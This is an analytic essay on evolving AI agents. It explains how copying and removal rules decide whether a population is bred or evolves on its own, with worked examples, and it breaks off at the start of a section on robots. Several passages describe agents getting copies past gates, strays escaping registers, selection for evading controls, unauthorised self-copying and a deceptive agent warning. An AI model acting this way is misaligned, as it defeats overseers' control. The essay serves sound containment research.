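# Who controls reproduction when AI agents evolve: the design choices that turn artificial selection into natural selection

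## Artificial and natural selection in an evolutionary AI experiment

In an evolutionary AI experiment, researchers improve AI systems over many rounds by copying them, varying the copies, testing the results and discarding some of them. The systems are often AI agents, which are language models that work through a program called the agent scaffold, which gives them tools, memory and a working procedure. Researchers usually mean to breed agents for some purpose, such as repairing software. But if agents can influence how many copies of them are made or how long they last, the types that spread will be those that copy and persist best, which may not be the types the researchers wanted.

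In artificial selection, a person chooses which candidates reproduce, directly or through a rule they set, based on a trait they want. In natural selection, candidates spread because their own traits help them survive or make more copies of themselves, regardless of what anyone wants.

### How one round runs

The experimenter begins with a varied population of candidates. A controlling program, the outer loop, picks parents and copies them with alterations. These may be random edits or changes that a language model writes, intended to improve the candidate. The outer loop then runs the experimenter's test on each candidate and records the score. It removes enough candidates to bring the population back to its planned size, and the next round starts from those that remain.

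Heritable code is everything that a copy receives from its parent and can pass on. For an agent, this includes more than the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, tools, program code and adapters (small sets of extra weights) among the things that can persist from one agent to the next. So a team that freezes the underlying model and lets only prompts and tools change is still running an evolutionary experiment. A lineage is a candidate together with its ancestors and descendants.

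Evolutionary systems differ in how they replace their populations. Aevol, a platform for simulating the evolution of bacterial genomes, holds the population at a constant size and by default replaces all of it at each step, according to *In silico experimental evolution*. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that evolves coding agents, keeps an archive of agents instead. In each cycle, according to the philosopher Maarten Boudry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the system takes one agent from the archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to repair, and Polyglot, a suite of coding challenges. Success on these tests largely determines which agents become parents.

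### Conditions that breeding and wild evolution both meet

The standard account of when a population evolves comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents that contribute more to future generations have offspring that also contribute more (heredity).

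Lewontin's earlier wording of the heredity condition is slightly too strict, as the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith points out. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction by then, so it is enough that the trait passes from parent to offspring. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), Godfrey-Smith therefore mostly uses a later version of Lewontin's, which requires variation in a trait, offspring that resemble their parents in it, and different numbers of offspring for different variants.

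The conditions are very broad in every version. They allow any mechanism of inheritance and any reason for the difference in reproduction, and they do not require individuals to compete. Lewontin gives the example of two bacterial strains in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one divides faster, natural selection in his sense is already under way. The same would be true of agents with more computing time than they can use, if one type copied itself faster.

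Dog breeding also meets the conditions. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders kill aggressive animals or keep them from mating. Boudry and Friederich use this example in *The Selfish Machine?* to show that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions while people choose every parent. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic also meet them, though nobody chooses which bacteria reproduce. An experimenter who checks the three conditions therefore learns that the population will change, but not who, if anyone, is directing the change. Godfrey-Smith doesn't consider this a defect, since biologists have no theoretical need to distinguish natural from artificial selection, but someone designing an experiment does need to distinguish them.

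### Who controls reproduction

Boudry and Friederich apply biologists' usual definition of domestication to AI. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and so determine which genes reach the next generation. Animals that escape and regain control of their own mating have gone feral. Domestication is a matter of degree, and many biologists consider it incomplete in house cats because most of them roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. On this view, AI systems stay domesticated as long as people decide which of them to develop, copy, release and discard. They would go feral if they began to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do.

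Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, make nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026), between a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Boudry equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral.

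Tierra is the usual example of an ecosystem. It is a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations, without a person picking the winners. Parasites appeared in it, then parasites of the parasites. Tierra ran inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, and nothing got out, so an experimenter can contain a system without controlling reproduction within it. Boudry places the Darwin Gödel Machine on the breeder side, because people chose the benchmarks on which its agents' reproduction depends. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) disagree with him about how close present systems are to the ecosystem scenario.

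Older work with evolved machines mostly falls on the breeder side too. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* classes simulated robot evolution as a model of artificial selection, not natural selection. One reason is convenience. According to *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, researchers in many digital experiments hard-code the copying of genetic material and the organism's reproduction as a short-cut. This also gives them control over reproduction, whether or not they wanted it as a safeguard, and a designer who lets the agents do the copying gives up that control.

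Many cases fall between full breeding and a full ecosystem. Godfrey-Smith later proposed placing evolving populations in "Darwinian spaces", along dimensions such as how faithfully copies resemble their parents and how far an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on accident. Populations near one corner are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, while others are marginal. Boudry and Friederich add the dimension that matters most for AI, the degree to which an intelligent agent directs the process. An engineer can direct variation by designing the changes, or direct selection by choosing among the results. Boudry and Friederich give selection more weight because, even if every change is random, whoever chooses the parents decides what the population becomes. By the same reasoning, an experiment in which a language model writes clever changes is not a breeding programme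 if nobody controls which of the changed agents reproduce.

### Why the difference matters

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour selfish AI. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument before responding to it. Hendrycks holds that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions because AI systems vary, developers copy features of the successful ones, and competition between companies and between states makes some systems spread at the expense of others. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism arises only in special circumstances such as kinship or reciprocity. Hendrycks doubts that these will exist between people and advanced AI, so he expects competition to favour systems that deceive, seek power and preserve themselves.

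Boudry and Friederich object to the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but breeders have turned wolves into spaniels under the same three conditions. They consider it a verbal matter whether breeding counts as a kind of natural selection, but they think it is a mistake to start an argument with the broad sense of the term and finish with the narrow one. They do accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that compete with one another for survival, resources and reproduction over many generations without human supervision. They would expect such competition to produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Whether AI systems compete in this way depends on how copying and removal work, and an experimenter can create such competition by design or by accident.

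AI systems can be unsafe even when humans control their reproduction. An army that breeds AI systems for lethality has domesticated them in this technical sense, and Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". Müller and colleagues raise a further worry, which HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises: farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, while developers will breed AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape control. Boudry answers that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control. Chess programs are a limited comparison, though, because they can only play chess, while a coding agent can run commands on the computer that hosts it.

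The idea that artificial organisms could one day take control of their own evolution from people is older than any of these systems. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) traces it to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin. They expected evolution to run far faster after that change, because organisms would pass on directly what they had acquired during their lives and would innovate by design instead of waiting for random variation. Boudry and Friederich allow that capable AI systems might plan their own successors by explicit criteria, in which case foresight would still guide selection, but it would be the AI systems' foresight rather than people's.

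### Score and realised fitness in a population of 100 agents

A candidate's realised fitness is the number of descendants it leaves, which is separate from its score. In a strict breeding programme, the outer loop links the two by making more copies of candidates that score higher. This link is written in code, and it holds only while nothing else affects which agents reproduce and which stay in the population.

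Realised fitness also has to be measured over a fixed time. Godfrey-Smith describes two types whose members all split into two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but after four days one fast founder has 16 living descendants and a slow one has 4. An experimenter who logs offspring per agent, rather than per round or per hour, would miss this difference.

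An invented population of 100 coding agents illustrates the gap between score and fitness. It starts with 50 agents of each of two heritable types. A type A agent solves 60% of its test tasks and, left to itself, would make 1 copy a round. A type B agent solves only 50% but would make 1.2 copies on average, with one in five making two copies and the rest making one. To keep the arithmetic simple, copies replace their parent, as in aevol. After copying, the outer loop cuts the population back to 100.

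If the outer loop copies agents in proportion to their scores, A and B reproduce in the ratio 60 to 50, so the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. Suppose instead that the agents copy themselves at their own rates and the outer loop removes the surplus at random. The 50 A agents leave 50 copies, the 50 B agents leave 60, and the outer loop removes 10 of the 110. The ratio of B to A then grows by a factor of 1.2.

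| Round | Outer loop allots copies by score: share of A | Tasks solved, average | Agents copy at their own rates: share of A | Tasks solved, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55.0% | 50% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 55.5% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 57.1% | 29% | 52.9% |
| 10 | 86% | 58.6% | 14% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 59.7% | 2.5% | 50.3% |

These are expected values; in a real run, chance would move the counts by a few agents either way each round. If parents stayed in the population alongside their copies, A would multiply by 2 and B by 2.2 each round in the self-copying case. B would still gain on A, but it would need about twice as many rounds to get as far.

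Lewontin's conditions hold in both halves of the table, and the agents and the test are identical. Where the agents copy at their own rates, the test still runs every round and its scores are still accurate, but they don't affect which agents leave descendants. This differs from the more familiar problem in which selection follows the scores but the test measures the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao show in a mathematical model that, when the evaluation target is wrong, a wider search only brings agents to the wrong behaviour sooner while their measured performance goes up.

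Four design choices determine which half of the table an experiment resembles. Either the outer loop or the agents can control the copy trigger, the event or decision that sets off a new copy. The removal step can take the lowest scorers first, which is ranked culling, or take agents at random, by age or when they run out of resources. Agents can receive computing time and other scarce resources as a quota, which the experimenter fixes and they cannot enlarge, or compete for them in a shared pool. Finally, agents may or may not be able to rewrite their own heritable code, including any parts that affect how often they copy.

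## Deciding who starts a copy

An experimenter can arrange copying in four main ways, listed here from the most experimenter control to the least:

- The outer loop makes every copy, and nothing an agent does can start one.
- An agent asks for a copy, and a copying gate grants or refuses the request. The gate is a check outside the agents that every new copy must pass before it runs.
- A fixed rule copies any agent that reaches a threshold, such as a number of solved tasks.
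- The agent makes the copy itself whenever its own code leads it to, as the programs in Tierra do.

This order depends on who decides that a copy should exist, and someone or something else may do the copying. In *Embodied artificial evolution*, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) describe livestock breeding as artificial selection with natural reproduction, because the cow produces the calf but the farmer chose the parents. An agent that runs the copy command on the outer loop's orders is in the same position as the cow. Their paper is mainly about systems in which individual robots or cells decide when and with whom to mate, and no central program runs the process. They warn that population size, which is trivial to manage in an ordinary evolutionary program, then becomes hard to control, because the population can die out or explode.

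### The 100 agents under each trigger

If the outer loop copies each of the 100 coding agents once a round, and the copies replace their parents, the 50 A agents leave 50 copies, as do the 50 B agents. B's tendency to make 1.2 copies no longer gives it an advantage, and A's better score has no effect either. The shares change only by chance until the experimenter ties extra copies, or removal, to the score.

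A copying gate can cap the number of agents without controlling which ones get copied. Suppose agents request copies at the rates at which they would have copied themselves, so the gate receives 50 requests from A and 60 from B. If it approves 100 of them at random, the population stays at 100, but B gets 54.5 of the places on average, the same as when the agents did their own copying. To cancel B's advantage, the gate must limit each agent to one copy a round or choose among requests by a criterion the experimenter sets, such as the score.

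Threshold rules have a similar weakness, because agents can differ in how fast they reach the threshold. Suppose the rule copies an agent each time it has solved 30 tasks. A tries 10 tasks an hour and solves 6, so it needs 5 hours. If B tries 14.4 tasks an hour and solves 7.2, it needs only 4 hours and 10 minutes. B is then copied 1.2 times as often as A, even though it fails more often. A threshold on the success rate over a fixed set of tasks avoids this. If the rule copies any agent that solves at least 55 of 100 assigned tasks, about 87% of A agents and 18% of B agents will qualify.

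| Copy trigger | Share of A after 10 rounds |
|---|---|
| Outer loop copies every agent once | 50% |
| Gate approves 100 requests at random | 14% |
| Gate approves one request per agent | 50% |
| Rule copies an agent for every 30 tasks solved (5-hour rounds) | 14% |
| Agents copy themselves, surplus removed at random | 14% |

### When a weak agent starts the copying of a stronger one

An agent can start a copy of another agent instead of itself. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train a few dozen networks side by side, each with its own hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate). After a minimum number of training steps, a network compares its performance with that of the others. In one version of the method, a network in the bottom 20% replaces its own weights and hyperparameters with those of a random member of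 the top 20%. It then multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 and resumes training, and no central process has to run any of these steps.

This is still breeding, because the researchers chose the measure used in the comparison. It also improved results on a set of 3D navigation and puzzle games, where a population of 40 networks reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 networks with randomly chosen settings and no copying between them. In the population of 100 coding agents, the rule would eliminate B in three passes if the scores were accurate enough to separate the types. The first pass would turn 20 B agents into A agents, the second another 20 and the third the last 10.

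A network that starts a copy loses its own place, so no network can spread by starting more of them. It could gain only by not starting one. A network that never made the comparison would never overwrite itself, however badly it performed. This can't evolve in Jaderberg and colleagues' system, because the copies inherit only weights and hyperparameters, neither of which contains the comparison procedure. A designer who used the same scheme for agents that can edit their own scaffolds would lose this protection.

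*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) later moved the decision to a central controller. When a short training run finishes, it sends a request to the controller, which picks a rival from recent generations. The better of the two becomes the parent of the next run. Li and colleagues chose this design because workers on a shared cluster can lose their machines to higher-priority jobs, and because some decisions need an overview of the whole population. They also restricted the choice of rivals because machines differ in speed and some hyperparameters change how long training takes. Fast agents cause the same problem under threshold rules.

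Each run in Li and colleagues' system carries two labels, one for its parent and one for the run that started the copying. Agent experiments should keep both, because if a log lists only parents, readers can't tell whether a type started many copies of itself or the outer loop kept choosing it.

### Agents that spend energy to reproduce

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, lets language-model agents decide when to reproduce. Twenty agents start on a 50 by 50 grid with 50 units of energy each and at most 100 time steps to live. They lose energy at every step and regain it by eating food. At each step an agent takes one action, which can be moving, giving energy to a neighbour, taking energy from one, writing or editing a text that stays in the world, or reproducing. Reproducing uses a fixed amount of energy, and the parent also decides how much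 energy to give its offspring. An agent dies when its energy or its time runs out.

Offspring inherit a personality, a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that the simulator includes in the agent's prompt. Each number represents one of seven traits, the five in a standard personality model plus honesty-humility and dominance. At each birth, every trait has a 50% chance of mutating, which means the simulator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. All agents use the same language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and its weights never change.

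The researchers call the evolution of these personalities extrinsic because the simulator hard-codes how traits vary and how selection works. By the definitions used here, it is natural selection. The simulator sets how much energy a copy requires and makes the copy, but nobody prefers one personality to another. The traits that spread belong to agents that gather enough energy, which they may take from a neighbour, and choose to use it to reproduce.

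The researchers compared eight conditions, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps in each. These are the averages for six of them:

| Condition | Difference from the core set-up | Steps until the run ended | Texts written per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | Agents can write texts but not read them | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Core | None: scarce food, brief guidance in the prompt | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No motivation | Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
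| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps, not just one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Creative | Prompt encourages creativity and innovation | 108 | 9.62 |

The other two conditions removed the personalities and deducted 10 units of energy for each text. The researchers list this deduction among the causes of early extinction.

Population size was as hard to control as Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk had warned. In the creative condition, the agents wrote texts and neglected food and reproduction, and the population barely outlasted the 100-step lifespan of its founders. Changing a few lines of the prompt was enough to cause this. Plentiful food didn't guarantee survival either, but those agents also had the longer memory, which on its own seems to have made populations die out sooner. The averages are rough because each condition had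 only five runs.

The agents mostly cooperated. They shared energy in every condition, and conflict, deception and killing were rare. One agent posted a false warning that food was sparse in the south, to keep others away, according to its recorded reasoning. The researchers attribute the cooperation to how developers train language models. This doesn't refute the expectation that natural selection favours selfishness, because even a full run covers only about 30 lifetimes end to end, evolution could change only the personality numbers, and the underlying model had already learned to be helpful. The results also focus on texts and social behaviour, not on which personalities spread.

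### Temporary helpers and heirs

Many agents start other agents without reproducing. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes Eric Drexler's observation that a single AI system may involve dozens of models, started on demand for brief tasks. A coding agent might start a helper to search a large program for the cause of a bug, read its answer and shut it down. The helper may run the same model with much the same prompt, so it is a copy in the everyday sense. But it leaves no descendants, and whatever made it better or worse than other helpers disappears with it. An agent that starts 30 helpers and leaves one successor therefore has a realised fitness of 1, though an experimenter who counted new processes would record 31.

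Helpers become heirs when they can pass something on to later agents. Saved notes are an easy way for this to happen, and the effect depends on who reads them:

- If the parent agent reads a helper's notes and then deletes them, nothing passes on.
- If the parent keeps the notes and its successors load them, the notes become part of the parent's heritable code. The parent's lineage inherits what the helper learned, though the helper has no lineage of its own.
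- If later helpers load and edit the notes of earlier ones, the helpers form a lineage. Suppose one of them writes that it is best to split every job among five new helpers. Each helper that follows this advice creates five more readers of it, so the note spreads whether or not the advice is good.

TerraLingua tested the role of reading. Each agent had a private memory of at most 250 tokens, or word fragments, which lasted only as long as the agent did. The texts that agents left on the grid could last indefinitely. In the core condition, agents kept extending earlier texts, and the longest chain in a run averaged 175 links. In the inert condition, agents still wrote texts but could not read them, and the chains stayed short. Another language model inferred the links from the logs, so the exact depths are uncertain, but the difference is what one would expect if records are passed on only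 when later agents read them. An experimenter can therefore let helpers write any number of logs, provided that new helpers start without access to them.

Agents also read texts selectively. On average, 41% of the agents in a community read a given text from that community, compared with 6% of agents outside it. Part of the gap arises because the researchers gave heavy weight to family ties and exchanges of texts when defining communities. The gap still suggests that a shared store of notes may not benefit all lineages equally, even when every agent is free to use it.

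The same model can serve as a helper in one system and as an agent that inherits traits from earlier agents in another, so testing the model alone won't show which role it has. Rana and Singh propose that an "evolvability risk assessment" examine the whole agentic system around a model. They want to give regulators a reproducible way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to justify controls on copying.

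### What a copying gate does

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) considers physical robots that 3D printers and assembly arms build from a digital genome. Because such robots could multiply and use up energy and materials, it proposes that they reproduce only in a central reproduction centre. The centre would track how many robots exist and could limit how many it builds per day. It could inspect each new genome before building the robot, destroy the genome if it failed a safety test, and test the finished robot before release. It would also have a "kill switch" that stops evolution by shutting down reproduction. People could also control the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs to function.

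For coding agents, the reproduction centre could be a service that alone has permission to start new agents. It would also keep the register, enforce the cap and run the tests. The essential ingredient could be the credential that an agent scaffold uses to call its language model, since the scaffold can't run without a model. This works only if the experimenter runs the model behind a service that the agents can't enter. If an agent can read the model weights, it can copy the model itself, so withholding the credential may not stop it from reproducing. Shutting down the reproduction service also wouldn't stop existing agents or any copies they can make elsewhere.

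Screening catches common faults better than rare ones. If a new agent does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, a test of 100 tasks will miss it about 90% of the time. Müller and colleagues object to breeding AI in general because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes some risk but answers that breeders selected dogs by appearance and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. However, a dog with a rare fault can do only limited harm, so the comparison is weakest for catastrophic failures.

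Eiben and colleagues expect evolving robots to find ways round the controls. They consider it very unlikely that robots will find a way to reproduce outside the centre. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing the data that people use to monitor them, so each robot should carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Designers might build robots with no interest in reproducing independently, but evolution could change that, so the centre would have to check that every newborn still lacks this interest. Robots might also evolve big eyes or appealing sounds, and people who grew fond of them might give them extra energy or hesitate to use the switch.

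These probabilities are different for software, because a program needs only storage and a computer to reproduce, while a robot needs a factory. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into host computers and made unauthorised copies there. They note that these abilities did not come from evolution. Even so, a designer who gives such a model a command line should not assume that copying outside the gate is unlikely. A gate also does not cover replicators that arise without a copy command.

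### How many strays a leaking gate produces

Suppose that one of the 100 copies made each round bypasses the gate. That copy becomes a stray, an agent that runs on the experimenter's machines without an entry in the register. Clean-up programs find some strays and others run out of computing time, so suppose each stray leaves on average 0.8 successors in the next round, counting itself if it is still running. The number of strays each round is then 0.8 times the previous number, plus one new escape, so it levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5.

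If strays leave exactly one successor each, their number grows by one every round. If they leave more than one each, their number grows exponentially until something outside the calculation, such as hardware limits, stops it.

| Round | 0.8 successors per stray | 1 successor per stray | 1.2 successors per stray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |
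| 50 | 5.0 | 50 | about 45,500 |

When each stray leaves fewer than one successor on average, the steady number of strays is proportional to the leak rate. Halving the leak rate halves that number to 2.5, and closing the leak lets the remaining strays die out. When each stray leaves 1.2 successors, halving the leak rate only delays the growth by about four rounds, and closing the leak after the first few escapes will probably be too late to stop the growth. An experimenter with limited time should therefore first make sure that strays can't sustain themselves, for instance by having credentials expire every round, and then work on the leak rate.

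The figure of 0.8 may change, though, because strays vary and pass on their differences. If one stray in 1,000 carries a change that raises its average number of successors above one, a standing population of five will produce such a stray about every 200 rounds. Most of these variants will die out by chance because each starts as a single agent, but one surviving line is enough for the number of strays to start growing.

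### Whether imperfect control selects for evasion

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, recommend gating replication, but they also argue that any control on evolving AI that is less than fully effective will select for the ability to get round it. They compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, so heavy use promotes resistance. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, adds the example of pests and pesticides, and reports the paper's conclusion that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete".

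Suppose the gate limits every coding agent to one copy a round and the outer loop removes any surplus at random. One agent acquires a change that gets an extra copy past the gate in one round out of ten. The extra copies pass for ordinary members and inherit the change. This type now leaves an average of 1.1 copies a round, while all others leave 1. If it survives its first few rounds, it will grow from one agent in 100 to half the population in about 48 rounds. Evading the gate is the only trait that selection favors here, and it would give no advantage without the gate, because any agent could then copy itself freely.

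The argument depends on evasion being heritable. If copies escape because of a random fault in the outer loop, and their descendants are no better at escaping than those of other agents, then the fault doesn't select for evasion. An experimenter can look for heritability by checking whether escapes cluster in particular lineages.

Boudry accepts that attempts to wipe out self-replicating AI would select for hardier strains, and he expects such systems to be very hard to eliminate once loose. But he doesn't expect them to cause a true catastrophe, because computer viruses, which he considers the closest existing parallel, haven't caused one in decades. A new virus may have a temporary advantage, and some viruses even mutate their own code, but defenders update their protection long before every computer is infected. He expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down escaped ones in the same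 way. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He thinks only an AI that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond could win permanently, and he finds that very implausible.

The reassuring record of computer viruses is weaker evidence about evolving agents than about viruses. In Boudry's account, hackers design the new viruses, so defenders have mostly faced human opponents who work at human speed. Even the viruses that mutate don't plan their next move, whereas a capable coding agent might. Despite this record, Boudry endorses Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

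The disagreement matters less for an experimenter than for the world at large. A long stalemate between strays and clean-up programs might be tolerable for the internet, but it would spoil the experiment, because the agents would be evolving to survive the clean-up as well as to repair software. The experimenter can also stop everything and reload the registered agents onto clean machines, which doctors cannot do with bacteria. Doing this every 10 rounds would keep the number of strays to about 26, even if each had 1.2 successors. It would not remove an evasive trait that had already spread among the registered agents, because the agents with that trait would be reloaded too.

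## Deciding whether the removal step ranks candidates

Even when agents start their own copies, the experimenter can decide which agents stay by having the outer loop use their scores to choose which surplus agents to remove. If the loop ignores the scores, the agents that copy themselves fastest take over, however carefully the experimenter tests the agents or times the rounds.

### Removal rules applied to 110 copies

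When the 100 coding agents copy at their own rates, the first round produces 50 A agents and 60 B agents for 100 places. The outer loop could fill the places by any of these rules:

- Random removal takes 10 of the 110 without looking at their scores.
- Removal by age takes the oldest agents first, or retires every agent after a fixed time.
- Culling the surplus by score takes the 10 lowest scorers.
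- Keeping the top fraction is harsher. The outer loop might keep only the best 50 and duplicate each of them.
- In a tournament, the outer loop draws a few agents at random and gives a place to the one with the highest score. It repeats this until it has filled all 100 places, and an agent that wins twice gets two.
- Under survival in proportion to score, an A agent is 1.2 times as likely to stay as a B agent, because 60% is 1.2 times 50%. Squaring the scores raises this to 1.44 times.

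Suppose the outer loop copies random survivors whenever a rule leaves fewer than 100 agents, until there are 100 again. On average, this copying doesn't change the shares.

| Removal rule | Share of B after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random, or by age | 54.5% | 86% |
| Tournament of two, scores from 1 task | 52% | 70% |
| Cull the 10 lowest scorers | 50% | 50% |
| Survival in proportion to score | 50% | 50% |
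| Survival in proportion to squared score | 45.5% | 14% |
| Tournament of two, scores from 100 tasks | 34% | under 0.1% |
| Keep the best 50 and duplicate them | 0% | 0% |

The tournament rows account for luck in the test, while the other rows assume exact scores. On 100 tasks, an A agent outscores a B agent about 92% of the time. On a single task, it wins only 55% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, because the two agents often both solve the task or both fail.

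Here, culling the surplus by score at best stops B from growing. A agents make one copy each, so they never produce a surplus. Even if the outer loop removes 10 B agents every round, 50 remain, and no A agent gains a place. With a real test, a few A agents will land among the lowest 10 by chance, and B will slowly gain. To shrink B's share, the outer loop has to remove more agents than the surplus and give their places to high scorers.

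Removal by age can favour fast copiers even more than random removal does. If parents stay alongside their copies, the population grows to 210 before the cull. Random removal leaves B agents and A agents in the ratio 110 to 100, while removing the oldest first eliminates all the parents and leaves a ratio of 60 to 50. One advantage of age limits is that an agent can't gain by making itself hard to remove, provided it can't alter its recorded age.

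*Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) points out that proportional selection needs a measured score, ranking needs only a sorted list, and a tournament needs only a comparison between candidates. Proportional survival therefore depends on the scale of the scores. If both types improve by 30 points, A to 90% and B to 80%, the gap is the same, but A is now only 1.125 times as likely to stay, and B gains about 7% on A each round. A tournament on 100 tasks would not weaken in this way.

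### How strong the ranking has to be

Suppose that B starts as a single agent among 100. Under random removal, the ratio of B to A starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. It reaches 1 to 1 after t rounds, where 1.2^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.2, or about 25 rounds. An experimenter who runs the rounds on a strict schedule decides how many days those 25 rounds take, but B still overtakes A.

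When survival is proportional to score, B makes 1.2 times as many copies as A, and each copy is 0.5/0.6 times as likely to stay. The two effects cancel, since 1.2 × 0.5/0.6 = 1. B therefore keeps its share, apart from chance, even though the test runs, the scores are correct and the outer loop uses them. If survival is proportional to the squared score, the product is 1.2 × (0.5/0.6)², or 0.83, so the ratio of B to A falls by a sixth each round. If B starts at half the population, it takes about 25 rounds to fall to 1%.

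The same calculation works for other cases. If B makes c copies for each copy A makes, B's score is r times A's, and the outer loop raises the scores to the power k, then the ratio of B to A changes by a factor of c × r^k each round. The ratio shrinks only if k is greater than ln c / ln(1/r). In the example, k must exceed 1. If B made 1.5 times as many copies as A, k would have to exceed 2.2, and if B made twice as many, k would have to exceed 3.8.

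In a tournament, a rare A can spread only if it wins more than 60% of its meetings with B. Almost every opponent it meets is a B, and if it wins a share w of these meetings, each A copy gets 2w times as many places as the average copy. But B parents make 1.2 copies for every copy from an A parent, so 2w has to be greater than 1.2. A wins slightly less than 60% of the meetings when the test has three tasks, and slightly more when it has four.

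A ranking that is strong enough at the start may later become too weak, because copying rates can evolve. Under the squared rule, A gains on B when B makes 1.2 copies a round, but a variant of B that makes 1.5 would gain about 4% on A each round. An experimenter can respond by raising k or by having the copying gate limit every agent to one copy a round. With that limit, c equals 1, so any ranking that favours higher scores will favour A.

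### RNA that nobody ranked

A test-tube experiment from the 1960s shows how much a population can lose under random removal. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a tube with chemical building blocks and the enzyme that copies the RNA. After 20 minutes they moved 0.02 ml of the 0.25 ml mixture to a fresh tube with new enzyme and building blocks, and they did this 74 times. They did not test the molecules before moving them, so each had the same chance, about 8%, of reaching the next tube.

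In nature, the RNA needs its genes to make new viruses, but in the tube it needed only the parts that the enzyme uses to recognise and copy it. A shorter molecule also takes less time to copy. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, report that 550 of the original 3,600 units remained. The enzyme produced the final RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight, and because each molecule was smaller, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises.

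*Viruses and Evolution* gives different figures, with 4,217 units for the full genome and 218 for the final molecule, "in 74 generations". The 218 doesn't match the original papers, and 74 is the number of transfers, not generations. Each transfer diluted the RNA 12.5-fold, so it had to double 3.6 times per tube just to maintain its numbers, or about 270 times in all.

The RNA lost its most important function before Mills and colleagues began shortening the incubation to favour fast RNA, so "breeding for speed" doesn't fully describe their experiment. They ran the first 13 reactions for 20 minutes each, then shortened later ones in steps to 5. The RNA stopped producing infectious virus between the fourth and fifth transfers, and by the ninth, RNA of the original length had disappeared. Mills and colleagues could date these changes because they kept frozen samples, and an agent experimenter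 can do the same by saving the heritable code from every round.

Levisohn and Spiegelman later got the RNA to evolve other traits without ranking any molecules. They cut the supply of one building block to a fiftieth of the normal amount for 10 transfers, then to a hundredth for 40. At the lower level, the resulting variant doubled in 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.81 minutes for an earlier fast copier, and its length had hardly changed. They also obtained a variant that doubled in 2.0 minutes in the presence of an inhibitor, compared with 4.1 minutes for its predecessor.

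An experimenter can thus direct evolution just by changing the surroundings, but only towards traits that help with copying there. Under random removal, coding agents would keep their skill at repairing software only if it helped them to copy themselves. Their prompts might not shrink as the RNA did, because a computer copies a long prompt almost as quickly as a short one. The agents would be more likely to evolve ways to save time. An agent that skipped its own checks and started its next copy sooner would spread, even if its repairs got worse.

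### Robots with and without a task

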